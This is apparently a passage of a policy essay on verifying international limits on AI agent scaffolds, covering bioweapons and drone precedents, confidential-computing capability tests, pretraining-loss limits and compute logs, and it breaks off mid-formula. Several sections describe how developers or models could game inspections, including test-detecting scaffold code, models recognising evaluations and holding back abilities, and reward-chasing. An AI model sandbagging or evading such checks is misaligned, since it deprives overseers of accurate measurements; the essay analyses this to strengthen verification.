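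The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate and required no routine inspections. A state that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1986, states also agreed to exchange information each year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but many did not submit it regularly.

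The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that appeared to develop civilian medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

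The 1984 report in the Reagan Library accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme and of involvement in the use of toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The first charge was correct, but the second relied partly on yellow spots on leaves in South-East Asia. Other scientists later identified many of these spots as bee droppings. Without inspections, governments and the public had little basis for judging which accusations were sound.

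Much better evidence came from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British officials pressed the Soviet leadership for access, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, including a chamber suited to testing aerosols, but their hosts denied having an offensive programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. That same year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States and gave a more detailed account.

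These events encouraged states to reconsider verification. In 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts known as VEREX assessed 21 possible measures, including satellite surveillance, declarations, interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring by instruments. They concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, but that some combinations could increase confidence.

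Negotiators spent the next several years drafting a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. Supporters, including the European Union, thought that declarations and visits would make cheating harder even if they could not prove compliance. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still had no verification system in 2022, when its members created a working group to consider how to strengthen it.

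Of the four cases, this one is closest to scaffold development, because the legality of the work depends on a purpose that the equipment does not reveal. It is also discouraging, since a programme of tens of thousands of people remained unproven for more than fifteen years. Inspectors of a biological programme can at least sample tanks, count production lines and examine the victims of an accident, whereas twenty engineers improving a scaffold leave no such evidence. A team that small also has far fewer potential whistleblowers, which matters for any agreement that would rely on them.

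### Autonomous weapons: the difference is in the software

A remotely piloted drone may have the same airframe, cameras and missiles as an autonomous one, in which a program rather than a person decides what to attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns for limits on such weapons. They pointed out that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be fairly easy to verify, because most of them have no room for people. A treaty that allowed remote control but banned autonomy would be much harder to verify, because converting a weapon to autonomy might require only a software switch.

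Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and thought states would find the attempt far too intrusive. They proposed checking each use of the weapon instead. Their method relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone.

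The system would work as follows:

1. An operator selects a target and orders the attack from a console that works only with physical keys, which identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The console records the information on the operator's screen, a video of the operator's hands and the commands given.
3. A tamper-proof recorder on the console calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the exact time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public.
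4. A second recorder, on the weapon, detects the shot and notes the time. It also receives the hash from the console, which shows that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the recorders and collect the hashes. The state keeps the records themselves.
6. If another state later alleges that the weapon acted alone, the accused state produces the record of that attack. The organisation calculates the hash again and compares it with the stored one.

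If the hashes match and the command came before the shot, that is good evidence that the state has not changed the record since the attack. The organisation learns nothing about the other attacks, because it holds only their hashes. States could therefore accept the system without revealing their tactics or the design of their weapons. Having to reveal such information was one of the objections to inspections under the biological weapons protocol.

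### Weak points of the proposal

A matching hash shows that a record is unchanged, but not that it was true when it was made. A state could stage the video or have a program supply the commands. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave an order is difficult, and aim to make forgery harder by combining several kinds of evidence.

Even a genuine record may show very little human judgement. An operator who glances for a second at each target a computer suggests, and approves them all, is technically making each decision. Gubrud and Altmann criticise a US Defense Department directive for leaving it unclear whether an operator could simply say "Go". They would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. A video of the screen could show what information was available, but not how carefully anyone considered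 it.

The most serious difficulty is that a state could obey the rule and keep genuine records in peacetime while preparing an autonomous mode for a major war. Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to conceal. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argue that routine inspections and national intelligence would reveal any programme large enough to threaten another state's security. In the 2013 paper, they judge that records, inspections, openness between states and investigations of suspicious incidents would together be enough to verify a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people and at non-strategic military targets. They write that states may need stronger measures for weapons of strategic importance.

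That reply is less persuasive now than it was in 2013. Developers can do much of the testing in simulation, and a large exercise with remotely piloted drones can also provide data for autonomous ones. Field trials of a new swarm would still be visible, but observers might not be able to tell whether a person or software was choosing the targets.

Governments have not tested the proposal, because they have not agreed to negotiate a treaty. In November 2026, a Geneva conference of parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate one. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries would continue their talks until 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to opposition from both Russia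 and the United States. The conference left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Some rules on the use of weapons work without inspection. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has a verification system. But those weapons offer limited military advantage, and their use leaves wounds that doctors can recognise. Rules on what AI agents may do in public could also work without inspection where victims notice the harm and can trace it to its source.

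Sealed records could be adapted to AI more easily than flight tests or test ranges. A company could store a hash of each version of its scaffold, or of each agent's log, and later show an inspector that it had not changed the file. But the record system for drones depends on registered weapons and visible attacks, and scaffold development has no equivalent of either. States would register every remotely operated weapon, so an inspector would know where the recorders should be, whereas a scaffold can run on any ordinary computer. After an attack, outsiders would also know that a record should exist and roughly when it was made. After a private test of a new scaffold, an inspector would not know to ask for a record.

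## Testing the deployed system

When a developer improves a scaffold in private, inspectors can still measure what the resulting agent can do. An agreement could limit ability, such as the share of a set of cyberattacks that a system may complete, and have inspectors test systems against that limit. The limit would apply whether an improvement came from more chips, better training or a rewritten prompt.

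Training compute has also become a weaker guide to ability. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Laws in California and New York use that figure to decide which models count as frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

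### What counts as the system

A test score depends on the whole system, so the parties have to declare each part of the system before the test. The declaration would cover the weights and any setting for how long the model reasons, the scaffold and all its prompts, the tools and permissions, and the budget of tokens, time and attempts for each task.

The number of attempts allowed can alone decide the result. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the average model scored 51% on a single attempt and 71% when a success in any of eight attempts counted. If the maximum allowed score were 60%, the model would pass inspection under the first method and fail under the second.

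Some parts of an agent are outside the program that customers install. OpenAI can change Codex's prompts from its own servers, so a declaration that covered only the installed program would miss those changes. An agent may also call a search service or a second model, and the owner of either can improve it while the declared code stays the same.

Many agents don't come from the model's developer. Customers of a commercial service can connect the same model to their own scaffolds, and inspectors would learn little about those agents by testing Claude Code. An agreement could hold every operator responsible for its own agent, but this would be very hard to police. It could instead hold the model's developer responsible for what the model can do in any good scaffold.

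### Testing without exposing secrets

Scher and Thiergart see three main difficulties when one state tests another's model: the inspectors have to test the right model, both sides have to protect their secrets, and the tests have to work. The developer wants to keep its weights and scaffold private, and the inspectors want to keep the tasks private because a developer that wants a low score could train its model to fail them.

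Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Nvidia offers a version for its AI chips under the name Confidential Computing. Both sides approve the code that runs inside, and neither gets access to the other's sensitive data. A test of an agent could run as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a test program, and both read its code.
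2. The developer supplies the weights and scaffold in encrypted form, and the inspectors do the same with the tasks.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the test program it has loaded and signs the hash with a private key that the manufacturer built in.
4. Each side checks the signed hash and then releases the key that decrypts its own material inside the protected area.
5. The program calculates hashes of the weights and scaffold and runs the agent on the tasks. Only the score and the signed hashes leave the chip.
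6. The inspectors obtain hashes from the machines that run the product and compare them with those from the test.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the scheme points out that the comparison in the last step could expose a developer that submitted a weaker model for the test.

Scher and Thiergart describe this comparison for a model's code and weights. For an agent, the hashes also have to cover the scaffold, and the protection has to extend to the ordinary processors that run the agent's commands. A live web connection could also leak the secret tasks out of the protected area. Inspectors could supply copies of websites instead, though this would make the test less realistic.

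In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of these techniques to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough to resist a well-resourced state. Anyone who extracted a chip's private key could sign a false result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that a state may suspect the chip's maker of having built in a backdoor.

Physical access can replace some of this technology. Two states could run the tests in a small computing centre that they build and guard together, but the developer would then have to bring its most valuable software to a building it doesn't control alone. If a state refused any test, the others could treat the refusal as a sign of a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes this presumption from nuclear non-proliferation.

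### Choosing a limit

Inspectors may be able to prove that a system scores below a threshold, but the parties also need evidence that systems below that threshold are safe enough. A system that completes 10% of a set of hard attacks may be more dangerous than one that completes 60% of an easy set. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats finding this evidence as a separate research problem.

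METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale whose meaning depends less on the particular tasks. It estimates the length of the tasks an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human professional. A limit set in hours could remain usable if the test changed, although the result would still depend on the kind of work and on the scaffold.

Inspectors would need to change tests fairly often. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours on one chip to improve a small model by post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%. By March 2026 the best score was 23.2%, and in August the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a system that scored 44.7%. According to MIRI's summary, evaluators' methods are still falling behind AI capabilities, though a slowdown might let them catch up.

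The agreement also has to include a rule for chance variation in test scores. A score of 50% on 100 independent tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. On 642 tasks, the number in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the interval narrows to between 46% and 54%. Applying the limit to the upper end of the interval would be safer than applying it to the measured score, because a developer near the limit would otherwise benefit from a short, noisy test.

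### Why a pass may not hold

Inspectors can test only the systems they know about. 机器之心 lists scores for Claude models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, scored 179.4. An internal model from September 2026 had already scored 181.8, and one from November scored 186.3. An outsider who tested every public Claude model in early December would have underestimated Anthropic's best model by 6.9 points, more than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

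Companies publish such figures voluntarily, but a state that was breaking an agreement would not publish them. A private scaffold is even easier to hide than a private model, because a developer can combine it with a model that inspectors have already approved.

A developer can also write software that recognises a test. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. A few lines of code in a scaffold could do something similar, for instance by allowing the agent fewer steps whenever the tasks resemble an inspector's. The hashes would still match, because the inspected copy and the product would both contain those lines. Matching hashes prove that two copies are identical, but they don't show how the software behaves outside the test.

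The model may also recognise the test. In a November 2026 note, METR reported that researchers had used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that knows a test is measuring its abilities has part of what it would need to hold them back, though this finding doesn't show that the models did so.

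A test result can also go out of date, even if the test was honest and complete. Suppose the limit is 60% and inspectors approve a system that scores 50%. Six months later, the developer releases a scaffold that adds 15 points. The system now scores 65% and exceeds the limit, although its weights have not changed.

PostTrainBench provides a real case of about this size. Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% with no special scaffold and 44.7% in Locus, a scaffold from Intology. Fable 5, a newer and stronger model, scored 41.8%. If the limit had been 40%, Opus 5 would have been below it in its ordinary setup and above it in Locus. A rule that allowed Opus 5 and banned Fable 5 would have allowed Opus 5 in Locus, which was more capable than the tested Fable 5 system on this benchmark.

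### Testing in several scaffolds

Inspectors can lower the risk of such a surprise by testing the same model in several strong scaffolds and using the highest score. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied how well results carry over from one scaffold to another. They analysed 30,859 task attempts from 22 benchmarks, using a statistical method that divides the variation in results among its possible sources.

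Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1. It is close to 1 if a ranking of models would stay the same with other tasks and other scaffolds of the same general kind. For one benchmark, the formula is:

```
                             M
reliability  =  ---------------------------
                M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s)

M = variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds
T = variation because particular models suit particular tasks
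S = variation because particular models suit particular scaffolds
R = remaining variation, including chance
t = number of tasks,  s = number of scaffolds
```

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t. If M and S are equal and the inspectors use one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks they add. With four scaffolds, it could reach 0.8.

Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of complete systems, each with a fixed model and scaffold, were more reliable than rankings of the underlying models. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for the systems. For the models, it was between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. The agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the same models on the same tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.85.

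These results support testing a deployed system as a unit, since repeating the test would rank complete systems in nearly the same order. They also show that a model's score in one scaffold may not predict its score in another well. The exact values are uncertain because the main dataset had only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark.

Enforcing a treaty limit requires more from a test than ranking models does. If a new scaffold raised every model's score by 15 points, the ranking would stay the same and be no less reliable, but several models might cross the limit. Hardy and colleagues leave such uniform gains out of the formula because they can't affect a ranking, but inspectors enforcing a fixed limit have to include them.

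The same study found that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, raised the projected reliability of rankings across varied tasks from 0.44 to 0.75. That would help with an agreement about general ability. It would help less with an agreement about one danger, such as help with biological weapons, because that needs a narrower set of tests.

### Margins and retests

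Several scaffolds cover only the methods that exist at the time of the test. For later gains, the parties can add the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggested, by setting the pass mark below the limit. In the example, a margin of 15 points puts the pass mark at 45%, so the system that scored 50% fails at once. Allowing for chance as well, with a one-sided 95% margin, lowers it further:

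| | 100 tasks | 642 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 60% | 60% |
| Allowance for later scaffolds | 15 points | 15 points |
| Allowance for chance | 8 points | 3 points |
| Highest score that passes | 37% | 42% |

It is hard to decide how large the margin should be, here 15 points. In experiments, scaffolds have improved on a good existing setup by anywhere from about 2 points, on ordinary software repairs, to 30, on unfamiliar puzzles. A 30-point margin would ban many systems that would never have reached the limit, and their developers would object. A 2-point margin would have been too small in the case of Locus.

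Regular retesting allows a smaller margin. If scaffolds added a steady 15 points a year, a test every three months would need to allow for only about 4 points of improvement between tests. But progress can come in jumps, and if one took a system just past the limit, quarterly tests would take six weeks on average to detect the violation.

The parties could also require a test after every change, but some popular scaffolds change several times a week. Testing a random sample of releases would take less work. An improvement usually stays in later versions, so inspectors get many chances to find it. If they tested one release in ten at random, they would have an 88% chance of testing at least one of the 20 releases that followed a violation. At OpenCode's rate of 18 releases a week, 20 releases would take about eight days. However, sampling works only for releases that the developer declares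 or publishes.

A failed retest is useful only if someone can act on it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw the new scaffold or limit access to the model. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone can keep improving the software around them. A model with public weights therefore needs a margin large enough for all later gains, while a hosted model could have a smaller margin and more frequent tests.

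### Testing the model's potential

Inspectors can also look past the product and try to find the most that the underlying model could do. They would give it larger budgets, try scaffolds built for the purpose and perhaps train it briefly to show abilities that its developer had suppressed. Replacing the product's scaffold with their own also helps if the product was designed to do badly in tests.

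Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* reports the two results separately. It gives one forecast for agents with little elicitation, which use no extra computation during inference, and another for agents with optimised scaffolds, tools and prompts. A treaty body could publish both figures for every model it tested. The limit would apply to the higher figure, and a large gap would indicate that the product's score understates what the model can do.

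Eliciting a model's full capabilities takes skill, and the people who know the model best work for the developer, which wants it to score low. One remedy would be to let engineers from rival states submit their own scaffolds. These could run inside the protected environment so that the engineers never see the weights. The developer would first have to check each scaffold for code that might leak the weights.

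### Current practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, contains versions of all these measures. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to test models with scaffolds and tools that match the expected use, and with elicitation at least as good as a likely attacker could manage. They apply a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. For their most capable models on the market, they update their reports to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. However, the code is voluntary, lets companies choose the limits and margins themselves, and was not designed for a state trying to deceive its inspectors.

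The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, publishes an open-source evaluation program called Inspect. Inspect keeps the tasks, the scaffold and the scoring separate, so a tester can run the same tasks in a different scaffold without rewriting them. In its guidance on elicitation, METR asks evaluators to look for "spurious" failures, such as a badly formatted tool call, that a developer could easily fix later. If an evaluator finds many of these, the measured score is probably too low.

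These organisations mostly test models that companies have agreed to show them. Their methods could help inspectors measure a declared system well but were not designed to find one that a state has hidden.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that avoids elicitation entirely. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text before post-training:

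```
loss        =  average over all tokens of  −ln P(token, given the text before it)
perplexity  =  e^loss
```

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its loss is lower.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's suggestion of "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale.

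That point may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If the recent rate continued, a model would enter Pachocki's range within two and a half months and reach the bottom of it within four.

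Loss has advantages as a limit. It sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before the later stages of training. It should also be fairly easy to authenticate. Inspectors would need to run the raw model once over a secret text inside a protected chip, without tools or websites. They wouldn't have to agree on how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. They would also have to confirm that the product came from that raw model, because post-training changes the weights.

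A scaffold does not change a model's pretraining loss, because the loss is calculated from the weights and a fixed text, without tools, tasks or repeated attempts. Opus 5 scores 34.1% in its ordinary setup and 44.7% in Locus, but its pretraining loss is the same in both.

Loss also doesn't reflect much of the effect of post-training. The table shows pretraining losses and scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. 机器之心 reports both from a reply by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

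| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful attempts. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

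Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap for 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's capability index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds at the leading companies. If it does, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. His date term covers everything outside pretraining, so it doesn't show how much of the 6.9 points came from scaffolds.

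### Comparing and gaming loss

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.50. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing losses per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead removes this effect, and Ivanov made this kind of adjustment.

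Deliberate manipulation is harder to correct. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its loss is infinite however capable it is otherwise. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it much harder to judge a company that changed its tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at once, since it could have good reasons for either.

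Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps to train the model briefly to recover hidden abilities. They warn that companies could keep inventing better training methods while the limit lasts, then use them all as soon as it ends. They still support the proposal as a first step, with a reasonable third party applying it, but they prefer other ways to slow AI progress.

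### What Kaplan would add

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. As 机器之心 describes them, loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, it is easy to make loss look worse, and the limit would pressure companies to train smaller raw models with heavier reinforcement learning.

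Kaplan thinks heavier reinforcement learning could be less safe, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, ratings of misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four related models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

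In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index for the model after post-training, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators placed inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

The index reflects a scaffold's effect only if the testers use that scaffold. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in public ones, so part of any gap between the companies may come from elicitation. An agreement that used such an index would have to fix the scaffolds and budgets or require the best known ones. Because the index averages many benchmarks, a scaffold that made an agent much better at cyberattacks and little else might hardly move it. A limit on a specific danger therefore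 still needs its own test.

Kaplan argues that companies would be less willing to distort an index than a loss, because customers care about the abilities the index measures. That holds for a product on sale, but a developer that kept its best scaffold for internal use could submit an ordinary one for testing without losing customers.

The measure of AI's contribution to AI research covers the most, because it would reflect a better scaffold that sped up research even if no benchmark had included that scaffold. Setting a firm limit on it would be harder, because research can also speed up when a company hires more people or buys more chips. PostTrainBench measures a small part of the same ability under fixed conditions, and changing the scaffold there added 10.6 points.

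Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Evaluators could test the model during that time. The wait would begin when training ended, so a new scaffold for an older model would not start another wait unless the companies included scaffolds in the rule.

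## Records of how computing power is used

A test covers one version of a system on one day. Records of computing use could cover the time between tests. Engineers can write an agent's scaffold on a laptop, but the working agent sends text to a model at each step, and the largest models run on chips in data centres. The operator of those chips can log every request, and an inspector can check the log.

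### Accounting for inference

Compute accounting means matching chip use to declared work. In the method that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes for inference, the operator declares which model ran, on which chips, and with what inputs and outputs. The inspector reruns a random sample of the recorded prompts through the declared model on trusted chips. If the outputs match, the declared model probably produced them. The inspector then adds up the chip time the declared work needed and compares it with the chip time available.

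Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares 6.5 million hours of inference and 0.5 million hours of idle time. That leaves 0.2 million hours, or 2.8%, unexplained. The gap may be a measurement error, but it is also enough for five teams to each run the month of scaffold tests estimated earlier, which uses 36,000 chip-hours per team.

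Running a prompt twice doesn't always give the same answer. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the operator has to record the random numbers as well. Different chips can also give slightly different results for the same calculation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that operators could probably control the chips' random behaviour with little overhead for inference.

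The total is harder to check because a chip may perform anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of the calculations it is capable of, depending on the task and the code. The hours it was switched on are therefore a poor measure of how much work it did. Hidden work might still make the declared work look too slow, or make the chips draw more power than the declared work needs. A current probe like the one Kimpson tested could detect some of these mismatches.

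Cryptography may eventually replace some of the re-running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system based on zkSNARKs. These short proofs show that a calculation was done correctly and reveal nothing else about it. A provider commits to one model and then proves that this model produced each response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help auditors check limits on the pace of AI development. The proofs would not identify the scaffold, the program that wrote the prompt, because they would cover only the model's calculation.

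States could not rely on these methods today. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on data-centre computation were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty pausing training now would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better verification tools would let states turn them back on.

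### Dean and Larsen's log

The plan by Dean and Larsen to slow AI by moving chips away from capabilities research depends on detailed records of this kind. Each company would keep a database of all the work on its chips, with the chip-hours, type of chip and time of each job. The other details depend on the type of work:

| Type of work | Person or account | Other contents of the entry |
|---|---|---|
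| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets, links to any agents and jobs it started, and to the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the material feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Access key | Model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the material feeds into training, links to research jobs it launched |
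| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, number of tokens, transcript, links to the work being monitored |

The company would then use AI classifiers and human reviewers to decide which jobs count as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and using models internally for any of these purposes. They acknowledge that many cases are hard to classify.

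Next, the company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and estimate how much capacity was idle. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not slowing down, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to customers, 7% is idle, 4% runs safeguards and 4% goes to other research. The remaining 2% serves customers but produces material that the company later uses for training, so it also counts as capabilities work, bringing that total to 66%.

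The company might publish these shares every two weeks, along with its methods, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities research, selected at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen would first put the report in the safety framework that California law already requires, and later move it to financial disclosures or another channel with real penalties for false statements.

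An independent auditor would check each report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's work into confirming that the company used its visible compute as claimed and confirming that it has no hidden compute. Lifland argues that even rules that don't mention compute, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally, need both checks, because a company could break them on chips that nobody monitors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends giving auditors the same access as a privileged employee, so that they can confirm that work logged as serving customers does serve them and that the company isn't training on the results.

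Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their scheme too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. That figure is an estimate, not the result of a trial, and they write that they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan.

### How scaffold tests would appear in the log

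The log would give an auditor much more information about scaffold work than a power meter could. If a company tested a new scaffold on its own chips, the log would record the tests as internal use of a model, usually with transcripts. An auditor who grouped the transcripts by task would see the same 642 tasks repeated, and could then ask which scaffold the company was testing and whether it had counted the tests as capabilities research.

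The published reports alone would be less likely to reveal tests that the company had put in the wrong category. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, 11% of compute goes to research unrelated to capabilities. For a company with a million H100s, the scaffold tests would make up about 0.05% of that category. They would have a 1.4% chance of being among the 30 projects in a given report, and a 30% chance of appearing at least once in a year of 26 reports. If they did appear, the company could still describe them misleadingly, so the auditor would have to compare the description with the log.

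A log of chip use would not record an engineer writing code by hand. AI Futures Project considers a rule that would reserve all of a company's compute for customers, and acknowledges that people could still make inference more efficient. People at the company could also keep writing scaffolds and test them through another company's service.

### Declaring a scaffold without revealing it

A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proposes records that rival states could check without seeing each other's secrets. It argues that totals such as training compute, or the ratio of training to inference, give too little information to tell whether a state is following detailed rules. One of its sample rules would require developers to declare models and scaffolds to at least one independent body, submitting a hash of each scaffold instead of the file itself.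 Another would require approval before anyone used an AI system, even inside the company.

The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. Suppose a developer submits a scaffold's hash on 1 March. In June, inspectors ask for the file, load it into a sealed computer and calculate the hash again. If the two hashes match, the developer almost certainly had this exact file on 1 March, because no practical way is known to produce a different file with the same hash.

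The match doesn't show that the developer ever ran the file, or that it used no others. A developer could register an ordinary scaffold, keep it unchanged for months and do its real work with a better, unregistered one.

A plain hash can also reveal a file's contents to someone who can guess them. If a rival suspected that the scaffold was a public program with one setting changed, the rival could hash each likely version until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeping the number secret until the inspection.

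Registration would take little work. Version-control software already calculates a hash whenever a programmer saves a set of changes, so a developer could automatically submit one for each of OpenCode's 18 weekly releases. Deciding who has to register would be harder, because so many customers of AI companies write their own scaffolds.

### Connecting the hash to actual use

To find out what ran on the AI servers, the draft proposes recording their traffic. Simple devices called network taps would copy the data passing over the cables, calculate hashes and send only the hashes to the inspecting state. The operator would keep the data. Inspectors would later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to load the matching data into a sealed computer. A program there would confirm that the data matched the hashes, check it against the rules and release only an answer in an agreed form.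 If the operator replaced an incriminating record, its hash would no longer match.

Inspectors might use the same records to check a scaffold. Most of a scaffold is ordinary software, so the registered version should produce the same next prompt when given the same model replies and tool results. If the recorded prompt is different, another program may have written it. This check would be easiest for an agent that runs entirely inside the monitored data centre. For a scaffold that runs elsewhere, the taps would record only the text it exchanges with the model, and inspectors would have to get the rest from its owner.

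Random checks can detect use that is too small to affect a total. Suppose that 0.005% of a company's recorded requests come from an unregistered scaffold, which is the share that the scaffold tests would take up at a company with a million H100s:

```
chance of picking at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

f = share of requests from the unregistered scaffold = 0.00005
n = number of requests checked                       = 60,000

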